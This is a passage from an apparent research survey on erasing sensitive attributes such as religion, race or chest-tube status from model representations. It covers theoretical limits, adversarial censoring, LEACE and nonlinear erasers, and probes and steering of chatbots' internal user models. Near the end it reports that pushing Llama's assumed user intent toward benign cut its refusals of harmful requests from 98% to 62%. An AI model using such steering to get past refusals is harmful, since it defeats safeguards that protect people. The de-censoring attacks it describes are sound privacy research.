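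He and colleagues conclude that developers should hide the attribute within each value of the permitted fact and accept the imputation. This makes sense when the recipient will have the permitted fact anyway, because hiding the attribute overall would then reduce accuracy without preventing the imputation. It makes less sense when the representation could reach someone who does not know the lunch orders, such as a thief with a copy of the database, who could use *W* to guess the attribute with an AUROC of 0.75.

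### Hiding everything except the task

So far the canteen has known which attribute to hide. Least-privilege learning has the more ambitious aim of producing a representation that reveals the answer to one task and nothing else about the person, whatever an attacker later wants to know. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) defined this aim precisely in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* and proved that it is usually unattainable.

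They first accept that a representation may reveal whatever the true answer to the task reveals, and they call this imputation fundamental leakage. They then measure how much further the representation raises an attacker's success rate, as a ratio. Suppose a representation of face photographs raises the accuracy of guessing whether someone is smiling from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. According to their theorem, there is always some attribute that an attacker is at least 1.8 times as likely to guess correctly with the representation as from the smile alone. This holds for any model and any training method.

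The theorem assumes that, for every possible photograph, each answer to the task has some chance, however small, of being the true one. Stadler and colleagues argue that this is realistic for subjective or badly labelled tasks, such as judging emotions or attractiveness.

The attribute in the theorem may be one that nobody cares about, so the theorem doesn't imply that a smile detector must reveal anyone's religion. To prove that such an attribute exists, Stadler and colleagues build an artificial one, which amounts to a serial number for the input. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely photographs, and the representation is a single yes or no that divides them into two sets of 500. The representation can at most double the accuracy of guessing whether the person is smiling, from 50% to 100%. It also doubles the chance of guessing which photograph it was, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. This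 doubling is enough for a simpler version of the theorem, which doesn't subtract what the true answer about the smile reveals. The full version needs a more contrived attribute of the same sort.

Stadler and colleagues also experimented with more meaningful attributes. They trained models on 13,143 labelled face photographs, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the task and as the attacker's target. For every task, at least one other attribute leaked by a larger factor than accuracy on the task had improved. A model trained to detect smiling, for example, helped an attacker infer whether the person was white. When the researchers retrained each model to hide its leakiest attribute, that attribute became harder to infer but another then exceeded the limit, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. The experiments show that a model can leak a sensitive attribute and not just something like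 a serial number, though 12 attributes in one collection of photographs can't show that every model does.

The theorem's limit can be avoided when the answer is a fixed function of the input. To check that a customer is over 18, a system can compute the answer from the date of birth and release only a yes or no, which reveals nothing beyond that answer. The same applies to any service entitled only to a model's verdict, not the truth behind it, because the verdict is a fixed function of the photograph. If a provider releases verdicts but keeps its representations private, people can learn only what they can infer from the verdicts. The theorem is most restrictive when someone shares the full representation, with its hundreds of numbers, so that others can build on it.

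### How much survives perfect erasure

An eraser with a single known target has better prospects. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues asked in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) how much of a representation can survive if nobody is to learn anything about the attribute from what remains. They make some strong assumptions:

- There is a finite list of possible representations, and it is longer than the list of attribute values.
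- Each representation occurs in only one group, so that the original gives the attribute away completely.
- The eraser sees the representation but not the attribute.

Under these assumptions, perfect erasure is always possible, but the erased representation can keep at most the information that the original adds once the attribute is known. For example, identifying one of four equally common words, "king", "man", "queen" and "woman", takes two bits, the answers to two evenly balanced yes-or-no questions. One of those bits is gender, so at most one bit can survive erasure. An eraser reaches this limit if it gives "king" and "queen" one code and "man" and "woman" another.

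Chowdhury and colleagues construct erasers that reach the limit when the groups have matching patterns of frequencies, as here, and state that no eraser can reach it otherwise. That seems too pessimistic if the eraser may use extra codes and some randomness. Suppose "queen" makes up 90% of the feminine words and "woman" 10%, while the masculine words stay evenly split, and the eraser has three codes. "King" always becomes code 1, while "man" becomes code 2 80% of the time and code 3 otherwise. "Queen" becomes code 1 five times in nine and code 2 otherwise, while "woman" always becomes code 3. In both groups, the codes appear 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, so the code gives no information about gender. Anyone who knows the gender can still recover the exact word, which is the condition for reaching the limit.

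A more serious problem is that the number of bits kept doesn't show which information was kept. An eraser that gives "king" and "woman" one code and "man" and "queen" another also keeps one bit in the evenly split case, but its codes no longer separate royalty from commoners. Real representations also rarely repeat exactly, so developers must estimate the frequencies from samples, which makes the guarantee approximate.

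*PASS* (2025) bounds how much a release can reveal about a specific useful fact if it leaks nothing about the attribute. The limit is the uncertainty about the fact that remains once the attribute is known. In the canteen, the lunch order holds 0.99 bits of information, and 0.80 of them remain uncertain once religion is known. Hiding religion perfectly therefore loses at least about a fifth of the information about lunch. The loss may be much larger, since the list of 300 names carries only about a third of a bit of that information.

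There may be no release that hides the attribute and is still useful. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) gives a test in matrix form for whether one exists. The test is whether one could change the mix of inputs so that the useful fact becomes more or less common while the attribute stays exactly as common as before. The canteen passes this test because replacing some Muslims who ordered halal with Muslims who didn't changes the number of halal lunches but not the number of Muslims. If religion fixed everyone's order, no such swap would exist, and any release that hid religion would be useless for planning lunch.

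### A parallel in image generators

Similar limits appear when developers try to remove a concept from a model that draws pictures. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, studied attempts to make image generators forget objects such as horses. Inside the model, prompts that produce a horse occupy a region of representations that overlaps with the regions for donkeys and foals. Let *κ* be the share of the horse region that overlaps with other concepts, *ε* the highest chance that any prompt still produces a horse, and *L* a limit on how sharply the pictures can change as the representations move. Wang and colleagues proved that unlearning must shift the representations of other concepts by an average of at least

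*κ*(1 − *ε*)/*L*.

If there is any overlap, a model that never draws a horse must have changed how it represents something else.

In a test of thirteen methods on five target objects, no method on average both suppressed the target in more than 90% of the prompts that named it and scored above 80 out of 100 for preserving related objects. STEREO, the most aggressive method, suppressed the target almost every time but scored only 18 for preservation. It scored 32 when the target was a castle, which overlapped little with related objects (0.27), and 2 when the target was a dog, which overlapped a lot (0.89).

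The parallel with personal attributes is loose because *κ* measures overlap inside one model, whereas *b* measures an association in the population. Wang and colleagues also tested only objects, and their proof assumes that the pictures change only as far as the internal representations do. A filter that deletes finished pictures of horses breaks that assumption and does not affect pictures of donkeys.

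### Where the theorems stop

The conflict that He and colleagues describe disappears when the attribute and the permitted fact are unrelated. If Muslims and non-Muslims ordered the halal lunch equally often, *b* would be zero, the last term of the covariance formula would vanish, and one representation could hide religion both overall and within each lunch group while preserving the lunch order. The two-coin example shows that the representation would still have to be built for that purpose. But no theorem in this section rules out hiding a single attribute that the developer has named in advance and that is unrelated to the task. Stadler and colleagues themselves note that hiding one attribute is sometimes possible.

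Having to name the attribute in advance is a burden because someone must supply labelled examples. To fit an eraser for religion, a developer needs a set of people whose religion is already known. A developer can't fit an eraser for attributes that nobody thought to label, and Stadler and colleagues' result rules out a representation that is safe against all of them at once. Few people would list chest tubes as a sensitive attribute, for example, though they reveal a patient's treatment.

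A general-purpose assistant rarely meets the conditions for hiding an attribute with little loss of performance. Unlike a canteen, which has one permitted use, an assistant may have to suggest restaurants, plan a week around prayer times or explain a prescription. Many sensitive attributes affect the best answer to some ordinary request. When they do, the theorems guarantee some loss, though not necessarily a large one. In the covariance formula, the conflict shrinks as the association weakens, so a weak association may cause a loss too small for anyone to notice. We would have to measure how strong the associations are in real use.

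None of these results limits a model that only refuses to state the attribute. If a chatbot gives the same refusal whenever someone asks about an author's religion, the refusal carries no information about the author. Refusing also leaves the model's representations and its ability to answer other questions unchanged. The refusal reveals something only if it depends on the attribute. For example, if a chatbot said "probably Christian" about some authors and refused to answer about the rest, users could infer that the rest were less likely to be Christian.

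## Experiments on erasing an attribute from representations

Even if a chatbot declines to name an author's religion, a probe may be able to infer it from the chatbot's representations. Engineers have tried to remove attributes from representations either by training the model so that the attribute never enters them or by transforming the representations afterwards. Both approaches are meant to defend against an attacker who has the representations. An attacker could get them when a phone does the first part of a computation on a photo and sends the resulting numbers to a server instead of the photo, or when a hospital shares numbers computed from its X-rays instead of the X-rays.

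### Keeping the attribute out during training

The best-known way to keep an attribute out is adversarial training. Suppose a company wants a network that judges gender from a photo of a face, but doesn't want the network's representations to reveal race. It trains three parts together: an encoder that turns the photo into a representation, a classifier that reads gender from the representation, and an adversary that tries to read race from it. Training repeats these steps many thousands of times:

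1. The encoder turns a batch of photos into representations.
2. The adversary guesses each person's race, and the training procedure adjusts the adversary to improve its guesses.
3. The classifier guesses each person's gender.
4. The training procedure adjusts the encoder and the classifier to make the gender guesses better and the adversary's guesses worse.

In the last step, the quantity to minimise is

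(classifier's loss) − *γ* × (adversary's loss),

where a larger *γ* puts more weight on hiding race and less on judging gender.

If training goes well, the adversary ends up doing no better than guessing. But the encoder has only learned to defeat that one adversary, which had to train while the representations kept changing. A new probe has an easier task because it trains on the finished representations. Elazar and Goldberg showed in 2018 that classifiers trained afterwards could still recover demographic attributes from representations of text, as Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham recount in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026).

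Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained small networks on seven simple tasks and found that each network's representations revealed information the task didn't require, which they called overlearning. They then repeated the training with an adversary ("censoring") and measured how much of this information a new probe of the same design as the adversary could still recover. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four of the tasks.

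| Task and hidden attribute | Baseline for the attribute | Probe, no censoring | Probe, after censoring | Probe, after de-censoring | Task accuracy, before and after censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality risk from health records; age band | 16.0 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 84.3, 80.2 |
| Gender from faces; race | 42.5 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 59.4 | 90.4, 90.2 |
| Score from Yelp reviews; author | 15.9 | 33.1 | 27.3 | 31.4 | 57.8, 56.8 |
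| Age from tweets; author | 6.9 | 38.5 | 34.3 | 36.6 | 76.2, 58.0 |

Censoring lowered the tweet model's accuracy on its own task by 18 points and the attacker's accuracy by only 4. It seemed to work better for race until the attacker tried de-censoring, which starts with training a separate model to recognise race, using the attacker's own labelled photos. The attacker then trains a small network to translate the censored representations into ones that resemble the separate model's, and runs the probe on the translation. This recovered about two thirds of the accuracy the attacker had lost to censoring. Translating a representation can't add information about the person in the photo, so the censored representations must still have contained the race information in a form that the first probe couldn't use.

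An earlier study had reported much better protection from the same kind of training. Song and Shmatikov attribute the difference to the earlier study's test, which used a linear probe weaker than the adversary the encoder had already learned to defeat. Increasing *γ* didn't improve protection, and on the faces and the Yelp reviews it made the attribute easier to infer.

Song and Shmatikov conclude that overlearning may be intrinsic to some tasks, so that no set of features could reveal a face's gender without also revealing race or identity, but their own results are more mixed. They also tried a second kind of censoring, which limits how much information of any sort passes from the input into the representation. In a gender classifier for photos of 500 people, it cut a probe's accuracy at identifying the person from 33.7% to 10.6%, or 16.4% after de-censoring, while gender accuracy fell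 by only about one point. In a model that judged whether a photo showed an indoor or outdoor scene, it cut accuracy at guessing the exact type of scene from 31.0% to 2.3%, close to the baseline of 1.4%, and lowered accuracy on the task by less than two points. But race could still be inferred as accurately as after adversarial training, and at stronger settings some models failed to learn their task at all.

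An attacker who holds the weights can also get around censoring that covers only the last layer by attaching a new classifier to an earlier layer and training the combination briefly on a small labelled set. To block this, Song and Shmatikov censored the earlier layers of the 500-person gender classifier. At the strongest setting, censoring the first layer reduced gender accuracy by 45 points, to the baseline. The low layers detect general visual features such as edges and textures, and a model needs many of these both to judge gender and to recognise a person.

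They also trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, so the training data contained no racial differences. When they showed these models faces of four races, a probe identified race from the representations with 61% to 62% accuracy, almost the same as for a model trained on all four. No adversary could have prevented this, because an adversary needs examples of more than one race to learn what to hide.

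### Race in medical images

Removing an attribute from the input requires knowing which parts of the input reveal it. In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that neural networks could recognise a patient's race from medical images, including X-rays, but the researchers could not identify the feature responsible. Without knowing that feature, a hospital can't remove it from an X-ray the way it can blur a patient's name.

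Later work moved from purpose-built classifiers to foundation models, large general-purpose networks whose representations many hospitals can reuse for different tasks. A 2023 study cited by He and colleagues found protected characteristics in the representations of chest X-ray models. They also cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which such representations retained demographic attributes, although nobody had trained any of these models to recognise demographics.

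Erasing the attribute from the representations may still be possible when no one knows what in the image reveals it, because erasure methods need only labels for which group each patient belongs to.

### Erasing with a formula

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the standard method for erasing an attribute after training. It involves no adversary and no repeated training. The engineer collects representations of people whose attribute is known and computes three things from them: the average representation *μ*, how the numbers vary together, and how each number varies with the attribute. *LEACE* gives the eraser as

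*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*).

*W* is a whitening matrix, which rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out. *P* picks out the part of the whitened representation that lies along the gap between the groups' averages, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening. The formula subtracts the result from each person's representation, which leaves both groups with the same average, as linear guardedness requires.

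Take four people, each with a representation of two numbers. The numbers are uncorrelated and average zero, but the first is twice as spread out as the second, so halving the first is all the whitening they need. (A common scale factor makes no difference.)

| Person | Original | First number halved | Gap removed | First number doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim A | (6, 1) | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | (4, −1) |
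| Muslim B | (−2, 3) | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | (−4, 1) |
| Non-Muslim C | (−6, −1) | (−3, −1) | (−2, 1) | (−4, 1) |
| Non-Muslim D | (2, −3) | (1, −3) | (2, −1) | (4, −1) |

Initially, the Muslims' representations average (2, 2) and the others' average (−2, −2). Halving the first coordinate changes these averages to (1, 2) and (−1, −2), so the gap between them lies along the direction (1, 2). Removing the gap subtracts (1, 2) from each Muslim's representation and adds (1, 2) to everyone else's, so both groups average (0, 0) in the last column.

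The whitening keeps the edit small. LEACE moved each person by 2 in both numbers, a squared distance of 8. Flattening the original data along (1, 1) without whitening would also make the averages equal, but would move people by an average squared distance of 12.5. Belrose and colleagues proved that no eraser of this type achieves linear guardedness with a smaller average change than LEACE.

LEACE doesn't take the task into account, so a small change to the numbers can still cause a large loss on the task. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduced SPLINCE, a variant that also keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label exactly the same. Suppose the task is to predict a quantity that rises with the first number alone. SPLINCE still removes the direction (1, 1), but it sends A and D to (5, 0) and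 B and C to (−5, 0), so all the remaining variation is in the first number.

The benefit is limited to certain cases. SPLINCE puts (5, 0) wherever LEACE puts (4, −1), so the two sets of points carry the same information. Holstege and colleagues proved that a linear model gives identical predictions on either version if the engineer refits it after erasure without a penalty on large weights. The choice matters when such a penalty applies, or when a fixed model has to use the erased representations. The second case is usual inside a language model, where refitting the later layers would take a lot of compute.

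### What nonlinear probes still find

In the four-person example, nobody could tell the groups apart afterwards because they ended up with exactly the same points. Real groups of thousands rarely match that closely. For a yes-or-no attribute, LEACE removes a single direction from a representation that may have 768 numbers. Suppose two of the other numbers tend to have the same sign for Muslims and opposite signs for everyone else. Each number can average zero in both groups, which leaves no difference in averages for LEACE to remove, but a probe that multiplies the two numbers can predict religion from the sign of the product.

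He and colleagues measured how much information of this sort is left in photographs of faces. They used CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photos of 10,177 people, labeled for 40 features such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each test, one feature was the permitted task and another stood in for the sensitive attribute. They tested 85 such pairs on the representations of four widely used image models.

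| Test after LEACE, average over the 85 pairs | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the people used to fit LEACE | 0.5 |
| Linear probe on new people | 0.538–0.554 |
| Small neural network on new people | 0.863–0.903 |

The first row reports a common check of an eraser, but its result was almost certain in advance because LEACE guarantees it on the data used to fit the eraser. An ordinary neural network still recovered most attributes after erasure. Even among people with the same value of the permitted feature, an attacker kept 91.5% to 97.3% of its original advantage over guessing.

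The features in CelebA are not sensitive in themselves, and most of the pairs were only weakly associated, so the dataset is a poor guide to how much other information would be lost by erasing a real sensitive attribute. But a harmless feature such as a smile works just as well for testing whether linear erasure prevents a nonlinear classifier from recovering it.

### Erasers for nonlinear attackers

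To stop every probe, an eraser has to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute, not just match the averages. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) is one measure of dependence. Ordinary covariance detects only linear relationships, while HSIC also checks a large family of smooth curved functions of the two quantities and adds up the results. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the quantities are independent.

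The eraser in Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, reduces HSIC in stages. At each stage, a small neural network transforms the representations to lower their HSIC with the attribute while keeping it high with the original representations and, if available, the task labels. A second step recombines the transformed features to make useful content more prominent without reintroducing the attribute, and the result goes into the next stage. The process takes minutes on one graphics card.

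Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on short biographies and tweets. On representations from BERT, an early language model, the best earlier methods left attackers 8 to 14 points above the baseline, depending on the data. Obliviator brought attackers close to the baseline.

To see what else is lost when an attribute is erased, Akbari and colleagues erased race from representations of tweets labelled as happy or sad. The race labels actually mark dialect, either African-American English or Standard American English, so the eraser hid a way of writing that correlates with race. The researchers varied how strongly dialect was associated with mood.

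| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Mood accuracy before erasure | Mood accuracy with race accuracy down to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

The sad tweets had the opposite mix. Hiding race lowered the accuracy of mood predictions by less than one point when race and mood were not associated. When they were strongly associated, accuracy fell by almost 15 points, to not far above guessing.

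Akbari and colleagues blame the eraser's skewed samples, which misrepresent how race and mood are related. That is probably only part of the explanation. If the tweets used for testing were equally skewed and the two moods equally common, the gap between the groups in the bottom row would be 0.6. Zhao and Gordon's result on unavoidable errors implies that mood predictions from a representation that hid race perfectly could then be at most 70% accurate. Even an ideal eraser would have lost a little accuracy, and the remaining 12 points would come from the method or its skewed sample.

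Erasure reduced task accuracy less when the representations came from more capable language models. With representations from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model and access to the task labels, Obliviator hid gender in the biographies with only a mild loss of accuracy at identifying the person's profession. Akbari and colleagues suggest that more capable models keep gender and profession better separated. If so, future models may reduce the loss further, but the real association between gender and profession limits how far it can fall.

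Simai and colleagues' newer method, from October 2026, is simpler. An encoder turns the representation *x* into a shorter one, *z*. A decoder receives *z* together with the person's true attribute *c* and tries to reconstruct *x*. Training minimises

(reconstruction error) + *λ* × HSIC(*z*, *c*).

Because the decoder gets the attribute separately, storing it in *z* adds a penalty without helping the decoder. Storing everything else does help, including details that matter for tasks nobody has thought of. So the engineer needs labels for the attribute but not for any task.

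Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and *z* is independent of *c*, then *z* keeps as much information about the original as any representation that hides the attribute can. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will meet these two conditions. It also assumes that everything else in the representation is independent of the attribute, which is false for gender and profession. In a simulation that gradually broke this assumption, a probe for the attribute never did better than guessing. The representation lost information about the one hidden factor that was entangled with the attribute, but only a little when the entanglement was mild. It kept almost all the information about two unrelated factors.

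On the biographies, a gender probe was right about 56% of the time after erasure, against a baseline of 53.7%. Accuracy at predicting which of 28 professions a person had from the BERT representations was still about 74%. At a similar level of protection, Obliviator's profession accuracy was about 56%, or 61% when it was given the profession labels. Always answering "professor", the most common profession, would be right about 30% of the time.

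These figures come from the new method's developers, who ran each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. The figures also rest on one type of probe, a neural network with five hidden layers, although Simai and colleagues report further probes and statistical tests of dependence. The type of probe can greatly affect the result. When Akbari and colleagues tried a simplified version of Obliviator that erased gender in a single step, their neural-network probes scored no better than guessing, but a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that judges each case by its similarity to known examples, still predicted gender with about 80% accuracy. Neural networks did equally well after the researchers compressed the representations, so the information was still present and the first probes had failed to learn how to extract it.

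For that reason, Akbari and colleagues score each eraser against the best of ten probes. This is a sensible minimum, but a probe that nobody has tried might still recover the attribute. Nonlinear erasure therefore has weaker backing than LEACE in one respect. LEACE's limited protection is guaranteed to hold exactly on the fitting data, while the broader protection of the newer methods depends on how well they were trained and how thoroughly they were tested.

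### A chest tube that stayed visible

The experiments so far tried to hide an attribute across the whole population. A study by He and colleagues instead tested hiding it among people who share the same permitted fact, using the New Zealand chest X-rays. They imagined a hospital that shares representations so that others can build detectors for a collapsed lung. The attacker wants to know which patients have had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, and already knows the answer for some of them, perhaps because they are the attacker's own patients. This is realistic, since hospitals that share data often treat some of the same people.

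He and colleagues developed their own eraser, task-conditional LEACE, which uses the LEACE formula with a different target. LEACE removes the overall gap between patients with and without a tube. Most of that gap exists because patients with a tube usually also have a collapsed lung, so removing it damages the signal the hospital wants to share. Task-conditional LEACE computes the gap separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, then removes both gaps. Fitting the eraser requires each patient's diagnosis and tube status, but the finished eraser works on any X-ray without either.

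The table gives AUROCs for the representations of RAD-DINO, a model that its developers trained on chest X-rays.

| What someone tries to detect, and how | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, with a linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
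| Collapsed lung, with a linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, with a small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker could still rank patients with a tube above those without 77% of the time among patients with the same diagnosis. Neither of the usual checks detected this, so the hospital might have thought the data safe. A linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, and the best attack without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone allows. The pattern was the same for two other image models.

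LEACE also made the shared data less useful for detecting collapsed lungs, especially in treated patients. Before erasure, the linear detector scored higher on treated cases (0.95) than on untreated ones (0.89), probably because the tube itself served as a clue. After erasure, it scored 0.61 on treated cases and 0.81 on untreated ones. A hospital that erased information about the tube to protect treated patients would therefore have made the detector less reliable for them than for untreated patients.

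Task-conditional LEACE recovered about three quarters of the performance that the linear detector had lost under LEACE, and treated cases again scored slightly higher than untreated ones. It did not improve privacy. The best attackers did about equally well against either eraser among patients with the same diagnosis, keeping roughly 70% of their original advantage over guessing. The recovery matters less for a neural-network detector, whose performance LEACE had reduced by only 0.02.

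On the faces, the new version's advantage depended on how closely the two features were associated. For the third of pairs with the strongest associations, it removed about two thirds of the loss that arises when the linear model compares people who differ in the hidden attribute. For the third with the weakest, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, since it may remove two directions instead of one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not reach the threshold for statistical significance that He and colleagues had set in advance. A developer would have little reason to use it except for a strong association, like the one between tubes and collapsed lungs.

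The experiments also included a method that other researchers had proposed specifically for chest X-rays. It estimates the average difference between patients with and without the attribute and subtracts it from the patients who have it. With a neural-network attacker, this raised the AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis by 0.07 to 0.14 compared with no erasure. Most of the average difference comes from the diagnosis. If two patients both have a collapsed lung but only one has a tube, the method subtracts this large difference from only the patient with the tube, which creates a new difference between them that an attacker can detect.

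### New patients, other attributes and other attackers

An eraser's guarantee covers only the sample it was fitted on. For the X-rays, the weak point was the group of patients with a tube but no collapsed lung, because the eraser had only about 100 of them from which to estimate a gap across 768 numbers. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the representations they were going to release, a linear attacker who knew the diagnosis scored 0.50 and 0.48 in the two diagnosis groups after task-conditional LEACE, which is no better than guessing, and 0.56 and 0.53 after ordinary LEACE. The task-conditional scores suggest that most of the linear leakage after that kind of erasure came from having too few patients to learn from. A hospital that knows every patient's tube status can avoid the problem by fitting the eraser on the collection it releases, but only if it doesn't keep adding new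 patients.

Fitting the eraser on the release doesn't help against nonlinear attackers, and He and colleagues didn't build a nonlinear version. Obliviator and the method from Simai and colleagues protect much better against such attackers, but they hide the attribute across the whole population. Because tubes and collapsed lungs are associated, even hiding the tube perfectly across the population would leave it detectable within at least one of the two diagnosis groups, unless the representation lost all information about the diagnosis. An eraser that hides an attribute from nonlinear attackers within each diagnosis would address both problems, but it would be hard to train with so few patients in the smallest group.

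Erasing information about the tube also doesn't protect other attributes, so the same representations may still reveal a patient's sex, age or race. Erasing each additional attribute removes more of the representation, and the experiments above tested only one attribute at a time.

Finally, all the erasers applied after training are separate from the model. RAD-DINO and the other image models in He and colleagues' experiments are public, so anyone who obtains an original X-ray can compute its full representation and skip the eraser. This may be acceptable for the hospital, which shares representations to avoid sharing the X-rays. But a company that releases an open-weight model can't control the inputs, so users can supply any photo or text and delete an eraser that comes as a separate step.

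## Experiments on what a language model internally assumes about its user

A hospital can run an eraser over its X-ray representations once and then share them. A chatbot computes new representations with every message, so an eraser would have to work inside the model while it runs. This would be easier if the model formed an estimate of its user, such as "woman, about 60, well off", in one identifiable place and its answers depended on that estimate. A developer could then edit the estimate without changing the rest of the model.

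### Probes and word counts

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported evidence of such a "user model" in Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot. The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, level of education or socioeconomic status, then trained linear probes to predict these attributes from Llama-2-Chat's representations of the conversations. "Reading" probes, which used the representation after a prompt asking the model about the user, were right 94% to 98% of the time. "Control" probes, which used the representation at the end of the user's message, were right 91% to 96% of the time.

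The control probes also served for steering, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to a representation while the model runs:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*.

Here *v* is a direction associated with, say, high socioeconomic status, and *α* sets the strength of the push. Chen and colleagues built steering into a dashboard, TalkTuner, which displays the estimates during a chat and lets the user change them. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), "Hi, how are you?" might shift the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might shift it to older adult. But a probe trained to choose among age groups ranks one group highest for any input, so a shift after a greeting may reveal more about the probe than about the model.

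*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, October 2026) raised a more basic objection. Garg gave the same role-played conversations to a simple classifier that uses no language model, only the frequency of each word, pair of adjacent words and short string of letters.

| Attribute | Most common answer | Word counts | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
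| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

All four reading probes score within the margin of error of the word counts, and all four control probes score slightly below them. Counting words in only the user's messages worked about as well, so the clues are in what the role-played users wrote. A model told to play a 70-year-old may well mention grandchildren and retirement. Any representation that preserves those words will let a probe find the age, whether or not the model has inferred it.

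Garg suspects that part of the signal is GPT-3.5's writing style, because a classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations scored only 76% to 90% on Llama-2-Chat's conversations. That fits the results for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations did better (93% against 88% for age, and 97% against 90% for socioeconomic status). But on gender, the two classifiers scored almost the same (77% and 76%). Those scores were probably low because Llama-2-Chat's conversations contained weaker clues to gender.

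Garg also compared word counts with probes that detect whether a statement is true, and here the probes did much better in at least one test. When both methods were trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, word counts scored 49% and the probes 97%. For user attributes, Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish a user model nor rule one out. A better test would use clues that take background knowledge to interpret. For example, a language model has already learned that hook turns point to Melbourne, but a word counter probably would not learn this from a few thousand training conversations.

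Someone who stole a copy of the representations could still use probes to read the attributes from them. These results also make clean deletion look harder. If an attribute is readable only because the representation records the user's words, there may be no separate estimate to delete.

### Rewriting the estimate

Researchers can get stronger evidence for a user model by changing the representation and observing the answers, because the words of the conversation stay the same. Holmov, Huang and colleagues did this with three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026). Their training data consisted of about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts.

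The researchers first gave the model a conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer, averaged over several wordings and orders of the options. They then trained two matrices. One compresses the representation at the end of the conversation into a "user vector" of 128 numbers, a 32nd of the original length. The other adds this vector to the representation in a second copy of the model, which receives the question but not the conversation. Training adjusts the matrices until the second copy gives the same answers as the first. Since the second copy never receives the conversation, anything it gets right about that user must have come through the 128 numbers.

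Holmov and colleagues changed the assumed gender from male to female by taking the difference between the average user vectors for the two genders and adding it to the representation. Across 86 attribute changes of this kind, Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the chosen attribute flipped 78% of the time. They flipped 21% of the time with an equally strong shift computed from the uncompressed representations, and 13% with a random shift. The user-vector method also beat the uncompressed version in the other two models, by 13 and 23 percentage points.

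The 78% is partly a product of the method, because the researchers trained the matrices to control these very answers. Refusals are a better test, since the matrices were not trained on them. When the researchers pushed the user's assumed intent from adversarial towards benign, Llama refused 62% of the same set of harmful requests instead of 98%. Random pushes had a much weaker effect, and pushing the assumed gender had no more effect than a random push. So at least one assumption about the user affects what the model does. For gender and similar attributes, the evidence from free text is a few examples, such as a story whose protagonist changed.

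The refusal result also points to a problem with deleting the whole user model, because a guess that someone means harm is also an inference about that person, and most developers would want to keep it.

The edit is also imprecise. It flipped 78% of Llama's answers about the target attribute, but it flipped 37% of its answers about the other twelve attributes too. And it replaces an assumption instead of removing it. If a man's vector is edited to resemble a woman's, the model still assumes a gender, but the wrong one. Giving every user the average vector wouldn't be neutral either. Holmov and colleagues found that probes classified the average user as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with low confidence.

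Their study also supports Garg's worry about artificial conversations. Probes trained on prompts that stated an attribute outright had macro-F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts, but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. (Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare answers as heavily as common ones.) Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on that kind of text. An eraser fitted to statements like "I'm a woman" might therefore miss much of what a model infers from ordinary chat.

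In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller parts that a developer might switch off. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct prompts in which a user mentions something about themselves, such as lifting weights at the gym, and asks for an imaginary Wikipedia infobox. They filled in the start of the reply up to "gender =", so the model had to name a gender next. They then estimated how much each neuron (a single unit inside a layer) contributed to the next word. One neuron's contribution perfectly separated the "male" cases from the rest (AUROC 1.0), and another did almost as well for "non-binary" (0.999). The best neuron for "female" reached 0.90.

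This is weaker evidence than steering. The setup forced the model to state a gender, and Arora and colleagues did not report changing these neurons to see whether the answer changed. They did report that test for neurons involved in naming state capitals. They also note that the model's inferences do not occur at a fixed position in the text. An eraser that edits only the last word's representation could miss them.

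### Keeping the attribute but cutting its use

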